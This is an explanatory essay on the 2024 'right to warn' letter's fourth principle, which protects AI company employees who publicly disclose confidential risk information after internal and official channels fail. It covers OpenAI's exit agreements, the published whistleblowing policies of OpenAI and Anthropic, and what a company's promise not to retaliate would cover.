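# Going public with confidential AI risk information as a last resort under the right-to-warn principles

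## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and its fourth principle

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles that would let staff speak about the risks of the technology without punishment. The first three deal with criticism, anonymous reporting and an open culture. Under the fourth, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish its confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the matter have failed (last-resort disclosure). This request drew the most serious objections of the four.

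### The basic terms

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger that outsiders do not know about. They may use an internal channel, which stays within the company and can reach its board, or an external channel, which leads in confidence to a regulator or other official body. Some go to the press or the public. Retaliation is any penalty for speaking up, such as dismissal, loss of equity, a lawsuit or blacklisting. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the standard argument for forbidding retaliation, which is that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and fear of retaliation keeps them quiet.

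Two sorts of contract restrict what employees may say about their company. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids them to share its confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts. An engineer who has signed only an NDA may call her former employer reckless in a newspaper if she reveals nothing confidential, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid this. Both contracts are also used outside AI. NDAs are routine at technology companies, and *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, by the attorney Shen (2024), describes non-disparagement clauses as long standard in separation agreements.

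Confidential information is any non-public information about a company. Trade secrets are a narrower category, covering information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method could easily qualify, but much of what would worry an employee probably would not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an organiser of the letter, said in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that he had been told Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed the account at the time. Whether a board approved a test is confidential, but knowing this would hardly help a rival build a better model.

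### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces a statement in which Kokotajlo wrote that refusing to sign would have cost him his vested equity within 60 days. Vested equity is stock or a similar stake that an employee has already earned as pay for past work. He put the sum at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the figure as about $2 million. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he did not sign.

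In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes her description of a lifetime ban on criticising OpenAI, under which even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews the documents she obtained. OpenAI had given at least one departing employee seven days to sign, where the original contract allowed 60, and had discouraged that person from consulting a lawyer. When employees objected to losing their equity, the company threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

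OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the terms. On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, that repeated the assurance about equity and promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports one exception, for people whose agreement bound both sides. Kokotajlo later said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that the strength of the public reaction had surprised him and that he kept his equity after all.

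It is less clear how much the retreat was worth. Mowshowitz doubted that a memo saying the company did not intend to enforce a clause was legally binding, and noted that it did not change OpenAI's control over tender offers. The original threat may have been legally weak too. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees without charge, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to get a promise of silence. Still, the threat seems to have worked for years, as Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

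OpenAI's retreat also concerned criticism and did not change the duty of confidentiality. In June 2024 Kokotajlo was free to call OpenAI reckless in public, and did, but he said on another podcast that giving details was "tricky" because the company's confidentiality agreements still bound him. The letter's first principle responds to the scandal over exit papers, while the fourth addresses the confidentiality restriction that remained after OpenAI had apologised.

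### Who signed

Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, while Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former employees. Kokotajlo said the anonymous signers feared retaliation. Three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

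Nanda said he signed partly to show that the request applied to every leading lab, not just OpenAI, and that he had nothing to warn about at either his current or his former employer. He later disclosed on a forum, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, that he had been under a concealed non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic, which released him when he asked. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely.

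### The argument of the letter

The signers argue that AI companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can and cannot do, how good their protective measures are, and how likely various harms are. They wrote that companies in 2024 had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not expect all companies to share it voluntarily, because effective oversight would cost the companies money.

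Some AI companies had built unusual governance structures to restrain this incentive, but the signers did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough. They named no example, though OpenAI's is an obvious one. Members of its board voted to fire Altman in 2023 over concerns about his candour, and within days he was back and the board had new members.

If government oversight is missing and corporate governance is unreliable, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But the signers argue that broad confidentiality agreements stop these employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that may be failing to address them.

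Existing whistleblower law did not solve the problem because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that trouble the signers are not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example. A routine safety test shows that a new model, with some manipulation, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is at best uncertain that the company has broken any law. An employee who confidentially gave the test results to a government agency could therefore lose her job and, under the law as it stood in mid-2025, quite possibly have no remedy.

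This is a good case for protecting reports about lawful but dangerous conduct, but a weaker one for protecting publication. The employee in the hypothetical went to an agency, and her problem would disappear if the law covered that report. The fourth principle needs the further premise that agencies and other confidential recipients will sometimes be absent, incompetent or unresponsive. The signers plainly believed this was true in 2024, when they saw no effective government oversight of the companies.

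It is also odd to ask companies for promises after arguing that no one should rely on them. Saunders, one of the signers, partly answers this objection in his commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He describes the four items as principles rather than laws, not fully precise but meant to show the direction that both company policy and legislation should take. He thinks outsiders should still be able to tell whether a company broadly respects them.

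### The four principles and the information each one covers

The letter does not say explicitly what each principle would allow an employee to reveal, or to whom, but Saunders attaches a type of information to each. His definitions are close to the ordinary ones. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Intellectual property and trade secrets are information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, weakening the company's competitive position.

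| Principle | What the company would promise | Who may hear the concern | Information covered, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To make and enforce no agreement against risk-related criticism, and to leave vested benefits alone when someone criticises | Anyone | Public information and personal opinions |
| 2 | To provide a verifiably anonymous reporting process | The board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
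| 3 | To support a culture of open criticism | The public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation | Confidential information related to a concern, except intellectual property and trade secrets |
| 4 | Not to retaliate against those who publish after other processes have failed | The public | All confidential information related to a concern |

The second principle also covers trade secrets, but only for recipients who would keep them confidential. Saunders wants the independent organisation to have a duty to protect what it receives, but also to be able to announce in general terms that a company is not behaving responsibly on some issue.

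The third and fourth principles both cover disclosures to the public. The third allows employees to raise concerns "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected", but the fourth has no such condition. Saunders's commentary suggests that the omission was deliberate, since he assigns "all" confidential information to the fourth and defines confidential information to include trade secrets.

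On Saunders's reading, the fourth principle mainly adds permission to disclose trade secrets. The third would already let an employee tell the public that managers had dismissed a safety concern in a meeting, without trying another channel first. If the fourth also excluded trade secrets, it would add little. The published text permits a more cautious reading, because the third principle mentions only "concerns", not confidential information. An employer could take "concerns" to mean only opinions, in which case the fourth would be the only route for disclosing any confidential fact to the public. Saunders is one of thirteen signers and his commentary does not bind the others, but the fourth principle cannot be read as excluding trade secrets.

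### The fourth principle clause by clause

Each company would promise, voluntarily and for itself, that it "will not retaliate". The signers do not define retaliation here or say whether it would include suing someone for breach of an NDA, although in the first principle they are specific about agreements and vested benefits.

The promise protects "current and former employees". Including former employees is important because a company that can no longer fire them may still be able to threaten their equity. The wording doesn't cover contractors, outside testers or board members, though they may see the same information.

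The fourth principle covers employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information", but the letter doesn't define "risk-related". Saunders defines a risk-related concern very broadly, as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could do so in the future. The dangers that the signers list at the start range from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. The principle sets no minimum severity or likelihood, and it doesn't require the employee to reasonably believe that the information is true. A court would want to know about both issues, but the signers were writing principles and left them open.

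Disclosure is a last resort because it comes "after other processes have failed", but the signers do not explain what counts as failure or who decides that it has happened. Saunders gives a few examples of proper and improper use, including an employee who goes to a reporter after a 30-day deadline for an answer has passed.

The rest of the principle qualifies the promise. The signers accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", which limits how much an employee may publish even when she is entitled to go public. They also accept that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, concerns should go through it first. That process has to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, so a hotline that reports only within the company would not be enough.

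Under the final sentence, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public" until an adequate process exists. Taken literally, this means that employees without such a process can go public from the start, so doing so is not really a last resort. The sentence also refers to "concerns", while the opening promise refers to confidential information. People who have signed NDAs have no freedom to "retain" when it comes to publishing confidential information. The context suggests that the signers meant confidential information here too, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

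### How the companies responded

OpenAI's reply did not address the fourth principle. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios, and a Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times.

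OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam publicly objected that disclosing confidential information from the labs could be dangerous and would damage trust. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic observer, thought the first three principles should be "entirely uncontroversial" but the fourth was "asking a lot". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the signers' specific allegations thin, but acknowledged that the agreements they had signed might be the reason, which nobody outside the company could check.

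The dispute over OpenAI's contracts continued in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, they alleged that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements illegally penalised people who wanted to go to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that it had made important changes to its departure process. In its account of its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI says it prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues they have the right to report to government agencies, including issues about AI safety. It also says its anonymous Integrity Line dates from April 2024, two months before the letter.

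## When internal and official channels count as having failed

The fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* works as a procedure with two branches. Which one an employee follows depends on whether her company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation:

1. Check whether an adequate anonymous process exists. If not, go to step 4.
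2. Report the concern through the process.
3. Wait for the outcome. If the process deals with the concern, stop. If it fails, go on.
4. Tell the public, without releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

The signers don't define "failed", "adequate" or "unnecessarily", and they set no time limit. In his commentary, Saunders fills some of these gaps with short examples about an imaginary company, AICorp.

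### What makes a process adequate

Read literally, the right-to-warn principles require a reporting process that reaches the board, regulators and outside experts. A hotline that reaches only the first two is therefore inadequate, and staff need not use it before going public. The second principle also requires the process to be "verifiably anonymous", so a company's promise not to look for the reporter's name is presumably not enough.

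In Saunders's example of a good process, an AICorp employee's anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, someone at a relevant regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and a technically trained official at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. This way, someone without a conflict of interest sees the report before the company can bury it. In his bad example, AICorp has a phone line to one board member, who can tell who is calling and keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

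Most real systems fall between these two. In a common design, a compliance department reads reports submitted through an anonymous web form and decides what the board sees. This probably falls short, because the signers want employees to be able to reach the board directly. They also want companies to "facilitate" reports to regulators, which seems to mean more than not obstructing them.

### What counts as failure, and who decides

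Saunders gives one clear case of failure. AICorp's policy allows 30 days for a reply explaining how the company will address a concern. An employee called Eve reports through the anonymous process and hears nothing in that time. She then talks to a reporter and keeps the confidential information to a minimum. In the contrasting example, Eve doesn't try the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. Because she both skips the process and reveals intellectual property, the example doesn't show what Saunders would think of someone who skipped the process but published carefully.

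Failure is easy to identify when a deadline passes without a reply. It is harder to identify if AICorp replies on day 29 that it has considered the concern and will go ahead anyway, or if it promises a fix but never delivers one. The recipients might also disagree, with the experts alarmed, the board satisfied and the regulator without enough legal power to act. Saunders writes that nobody should need to go public if the other processes are "fair and responsive", so an unfair answer presumably counts as failure too. But he doesn't explain how to tell whether an answer is unfair or just unwelcome to the person who raised the concern.

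Lawyers have criticised similar wording in a pending US bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of certain dangers only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and the employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete the phrase. The same objection applies to the fourth principle, which also depends on whether other channels have failed. Gitau and colleagues would separately protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This still leaves "failed" open to interpretation, but an employee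 could often rely on one of the other two grounds.

Since the company makes the promise, it would also be the first to judge whether a process has failed, and an employee would learn the company's view only after she had published. Saunders, by contrast, thinks companies should not retaliate against people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which would make the employee's own claim sufficient. Taken literally, that protects anyone who has lost an internal argument. Natural compromises would be to require a reasonable belief that the process has failed, or to let the independent organisation certify the failure, but the signers propose neither.

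Some triggers are easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment in which outside experts grade AI companies, includes a survey question about when a company protects disclosure to outsiders. Its listed conditions include an imminent risk of serious harm, management or board involvement, a reasonable fear of retaliation and a missed deadline in an internal investigation. The last condition is Saunders's test, which works only at companies that set deadlines for their investigations.

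### A hypothetical evaluator with three weeks

Consider an evaluator at an AI company who is testing a model due for launch in three weeks. She finds that it gives serious help to attackers. With the right prompts, it can take a person of modest skill through a break-in to a computer network that they could not manage alone. Her managers read the results and overrule her. She holds four things:

- a memo recording the managers' decision,
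- the test scores,
- the prompts that elicit the behaviour,
- part of the training recipe, meaning the data and settings that the company used to make the model.

Suppose her employer has the process that Saunders describes, including his 30-day reply period. She still has to use it after her managers refuse, because they are only the ordinary chain of command. If she reports on the day they overrule her, the launch comes on day 21 and the reply is due by day 30. If she follows Eve's example, she stays silent through the launch and for nine days after it. If a reply arrives on day 30 promising to look into the matter, she may have to wait even longer.

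How bad this is depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can still add safeguards or withdraw it on day 30, though attackers will have had nine days of access. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, it cannot get them back.

The signers make no exception for urgency. The evaluator could point out that they ask people to raise concerns through the process "initially", which might mean only that she has to begin there. She could also argue that a process is not adequate for her concern if it can't produce an answer before the harm occurs. The company would reply that the promise applies "after other processes have failed", and that a process with nine days left to run has not failed yet. Her second argument seems the better one, because the process is meant to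 get dangers dealt with in time. But AI companies launch models often, and an employee could use this argument for almost any objection to a launch by calling it urgent. Requiring the danger to be serious as well as imminent, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would limit this.

A good process should rarely reach day 30 in a case like hers. If the report reaches outside experts on day 0, they can run the prompts and tell the board within a week or so whether she is right. If they confirm the finding and the board launches anyway, few people would deny that the process has failed. If they find a mistake in her tests, she has a good reason to keep quiet. Including the expert body as a third recipient can therefore shorten the wait and partly answer the question of who decides.

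Anonymity helps her less than it would help most people. Her managers already know who objected to the launch, and they will soon work out that a report containing her test scores came from her.

The rule against releasing information "unnecessarily" gives only rough guidance on her four items. The training recipe should stay private, since it shows how to build the model and not that the model is dangerous. The prompts are her best evidence, but they would help attackers and are of no use to newspaper readers. Whether she needs to release the memo and the scores depends on what publication is supposed to achieve. A single sentence is enough to tell the public that the company is about to launch a model its own tests found dangerous. If the company denies it, she needs the memo to be believed, and outsiders who wanted to check the finding would need the prompts. Neither the signers nor Saunders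 explains which of these aims makes a disclosure necessary. The most natural way to comply would be to release the sentence first and the memo only after a denial.

### What the companies have published

When the right-to-warn letter came out in 2024, nobody outside the AI companies could say whether their internal processes were adequate, because none of them had published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its policy that October. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, later started a campaign called "Publish Your Policies". WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations, dates the campaign's launch to 30 July 2025, when OpenAI was still the only leading company with a public policy. In the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, AIWI demands at minimum that companies publish their policies and, more ambitiously,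 that they publish evidence that their systems work, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and how satisfied the reporters were. None of the six companies in its comparison published such evidence. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The table compares the two published policies with what the signers asked for.

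| | The 2024 letter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Any risk-related concern | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report | Current and former employees | Employees, contractors and others working for it; former employees where EU law requires | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners |
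| Anonymity | Verifiable | Anonymous hotline | Anonymous reporting through an outside platform |
| Recipients | Board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Compliance team, which may escalate to a board committee; staff may go to authorities themselves | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
| Deadline for a safety concern | None stated | None | None in its public summary |
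| Going public | Allowed once the process fails, or at once if there is none | Media leaks count as misconduct; an EU appendix describes the legal exceptions | Not mentioned in its public summary |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the evaluator's concern. Its examples of AI safety concerns include new risks from a model's capabilities and insufficient safeguards against known misuse. She can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify her. She can also report to an outside authority without telling the company. OpenAI lists several, including Congress and the California attorney general, who takes reports under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53.

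The weak point is how the company handles a report internally. The compliance team reviews it with subject-matter experts, but OpenAI describes the aim as finding out whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. The team may conclude that the decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement" and take no further action. That is a likely result for the evaluator, because her managers read her test results before they overruled her. The model would then launch on schedule even though the process had worked as OpenAI designed it.

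AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older policy and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least partly. It especially praised the new deadlines, which require OpenAI to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But these deadlines are for reports of misconduct. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI says only that the compliance team will tell the person who raised it when it has finished. The evaluator could make the 30-day deadline apply by alleging that her managers intentionally broke OpenAI's safety policies, which counts as misconduct, but that is a much graver accusation than bad judgement and may not be true.

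Critics had also worried about who handled reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that reports under the older policy went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The compliance team now has the central role, which AIWI counts as progress. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not shown how independent this team is of lawyers and executives, and that employees who disagree with an outcome cannot appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee.

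OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether it protects staff who go public. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies protect staff who take a serious concern to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels are compromised, out of reach or too slow. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, "Full", which at face value means it accepted something close to the fourth principle. But its policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. The note it attached to its survey answer mentions only agencies that enforce laws, and in reply to another question it acknowledged having confidentiality clauses that could affect "some forms of public disclosure". OpenAI almost certainly did not mean that it would protect an employee who gives a confidential memo to a journalist. The discrepancy is also a reason to be cautious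 about indexes that rely partly on companies' own reports.

OpenAI discusses possible legal protection for going public only in the policy's appendix for the European Union, where it describes legal rights that its EU staff already have.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower. It takes reports of suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the policy's publication, which no regulator or scandal had forced, and noted that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its system works. Under the policy published in December, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior figure at the company, or to its president if the report was about that officer. In a change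 log for the framework, Anthropic (2026) says it later added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. It released that version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March.

The limited scope could exclude the evaluator altogether. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists the dangers for which the Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It assesses help with cyberattacks under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A model that helps people break into computer networks might therefore not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. Besides the internal channel for reporting breaches, Anthropic has two other internal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general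 forum for safety concerns. It describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the other three. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said that it had a policy, but that the policy was not public and applied only to xAI employees. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI again said that the policy was not public. It did not return the 2026 survey. For Google DeepMind, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to Google's general code of conduct, which is not written for AI risks. AIWI cites an evaluation of internal whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

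In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind the grade concern whistleblowing. The index describes Meta's scores for policy quality as reasonable but undermined by the company's conduct. Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. An employee deciding whether to trust Meta's process would probably give more weight to that ruling than to the wording of the policy.

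#### Whether staff would use these channels

A process that staff don't know about or don't trust can do little for them. AIWI reports in its open call that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed at the leading companies did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The interviews and the survey may well have attracted discontented people, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

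Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing, suggest that the fear of retaliation is reasonable. AIWI reports that 75 percent of those with successful cases in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company, and that people who had done so accounted for 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The second figure is high partly because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, under the fourth principle, employees must use an internal process before they can publish, and that process is where they are most exposed. This is a strong reason to insist on anonymity that outsiders can verify and on reports that reach someone outside the company at the same time.

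### The missing expert body

No organisation of the kind the signers described seems to exist. It would have to accept confidential reports directly from employees, understand the technology and be independent of the company. According to Saunders, it would also have to be able to say publicly, in general terms, that a company is behaving irresponsibly. Several organisations do part of this.

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are probably the closest matches to Saunders's example of a government body with expertise but no regulatory power. Both test models before release, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both had early access to GPT-5.5. But testing a model that OpenAI chose to share is different from hearing complaints about the company, and OpenAI does not name either body among the authorities to which its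 staff may report.

Private testing firms have the technical skill, but they are not free to speak. OpenAI said in the same survey that results from pre-launch testing are covered by an NDA or need its approval before publication. A firm bound by such terms could not issue the kind of warning Saunders has in mind without the consent of the company it was warning about.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines another option, an outside reviewer who checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning such reviews. Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior management, though the paper warns that some will censor themselves. However, the company picks the reviewer and decides how much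 of the result becomes public. A review every 12 months, which the paper suggests for more ambitious companies, is also no help to someone who has only three weeks to act. And a reviewer who asks only whether the company followed its framework could approve a dangerous launch that the framework permits.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts, but they must not reveal confidential information. The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, but the Office is a regulator. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, draw lessons for a dedicated AI whistleblower programme from cases in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and recommend financial rewards as well as legal protection. That programme is still a proposal, and it would aim to uncover breaches of AI regulations, which the evaluator's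 company may not have committed.

On a literal reading of the letter, neither published policy is adequate, and there is no sign that the unpublished ones are any better. An OpenAI employee who ignored the Integrity Line and went straight to a newspaper would not have violated the signers' procedure. This may be partly deliberate, since it gives companies a reason to build the process they lack. But a company cannot create a competent regulator, and it seems wrong for an employee to bypass a channel that might have worked because another one is missing. Saunders himself criticises Eve for skipping "an anonymous reporting process", and does not consider whether that process had all three recipients.

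A more sensible rule would require employees to use any existing channel that can act in time. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, she would report through the Integrity Line and to the California attorney general on the day her managers overruled her, and ask for an answer before the launch. If no answer came, or if the compliance team replied only that the right people had made the decision, she would have a good claim that the channels had failed. OpenAI would still have made no promise not to fire her for publishing.

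## What a promise not to retaliate would cover

If the evaluator's employer adopted the fourth principle, its voluntary commitment would limit only what the company itself may do to her. Prosecutors, immigration officials, business partners and other employers would remain free to act. The right-to-warn signers wrote only that a company "will not retaliate", so the company would have to decide which of its powers it was giving up.

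| Penalty | What the company could promise | What it could not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Not to dismiss her for the disclosure | – |
| Loss of vested equity | Not to cancel it or force her to sell it back | That it will keep its value |
| Loss of unvested equity | To let it vest even if she leaves | That it will keep its value |
| Exclusion from share sales | To admit her on the same terms as current staff | That there will be buyers |
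| Claim for breach of contract | Not to sue | That a partner with its own NDA will not sue |
| Trade secret claim | Not to sue over its own secrets | That partners will not sue over theirs |
| Blacklisting | Not to warn other employers against her | That they will hire her |
| Loss of a work visa | To keep employing and sponsoring her | What immigration officials will decide |
| Criminal prosecution | Not to report her | That prosecutors will not charge her |

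### Dismissal

A company fully controls whether it dismisses someone, but a promise not to do so is hard to police because the company can always give another reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

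In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) and two co-authors. Koch runs AIWI and is not a neutral observer, and outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

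A company could make its promise easier to enforce by accepting the burden of proof. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to presume that any penalty within 90 days of a protected disclosure is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California already does for some reports. If the evaluator's employer included the same presumption in its promise, it would have to justify dismissing her a month after she went to the press.

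### What a dismissed employee stands to lose

Equity makes up a large part of pay at the leading AI companies. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, put the median total pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. These figures are approximate because they come from voluntary employee reports.

They don't include a vesting schedule, but grants commonly vest evenly over four years. Assume that the evaluator has such a grant, earns the median, receives half of that pay as equity and has worked for two years without selling any of it. Assume also that the share price has not changed.

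- Her grant was worth $1,114,000, or four years at $278,500.
- Half of it, $557,000, has vested. The other $557,000 has not, and she loses it on dismissal.
- Six months without work cost her another $139,000 or so in salary.

She therefore loses about $700,000 even if the company leaves her vested equity alone, and about $1.25 million if it finds a way to take that too. The unvested part would be about $490,000 at the low end of the reported range and $635,000 at the high end. If the shares had tripled since the grant, all the equity figures would triple. A similar job elsewhere would make up for some of this, so her total loss depends heavily on whether other companies will hire her.

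A promise to leave equity alone would not protect the unvested half, because people normally forfeit unvested equity when they leave for any reason. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before his stock options would have vested. His resignation alone was enough for him to lose them. To protect the evaluator's unvested equity, her employer would have to promise either to keep her on or to let the equity vest when she leaves.

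Vested equity should be safer, but OpenAI's contracts show how a company can keep control of it. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, wrote that in the agreements people signed on joining, OpenAI had threatened to take away their vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. OpenAI has withdrawn that clause. CNBC found, in a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's stake at any time at "fair market value". Former employees had to tell the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted, and some asked whether they could be forced to give up their stock for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

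The company can also let an equity holder keep their shares but stop them from selling. In at least two OpenAI share sales, former employees could sell at most $2 million, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. By June 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion, according to the headline of Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*. While a company is private, excluding the evaluator from such sales could leave her with $557,000 that she has earned but cannot spend.

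Employees can't count on the courts to fill these gaps. Lessig argues that vested options are wages under California law, but Gitau and colleagues report that the court in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* held that stock options are not wages, which seems to weaken his argument. They think an employee could probably still recover vested equity as damages, but find that the law on unvested equity is limited and contested.

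### Lawsuits and prosecution

The company can promise not to enforce the evaluator's NDA, or agree to change it. Otherwise, she would have to hope that a court refused to enforce it on grounds of public policy. Courts sometimes do this for legitimate whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but the NDA can still be a powerful deterrent because few people want to be the test case.

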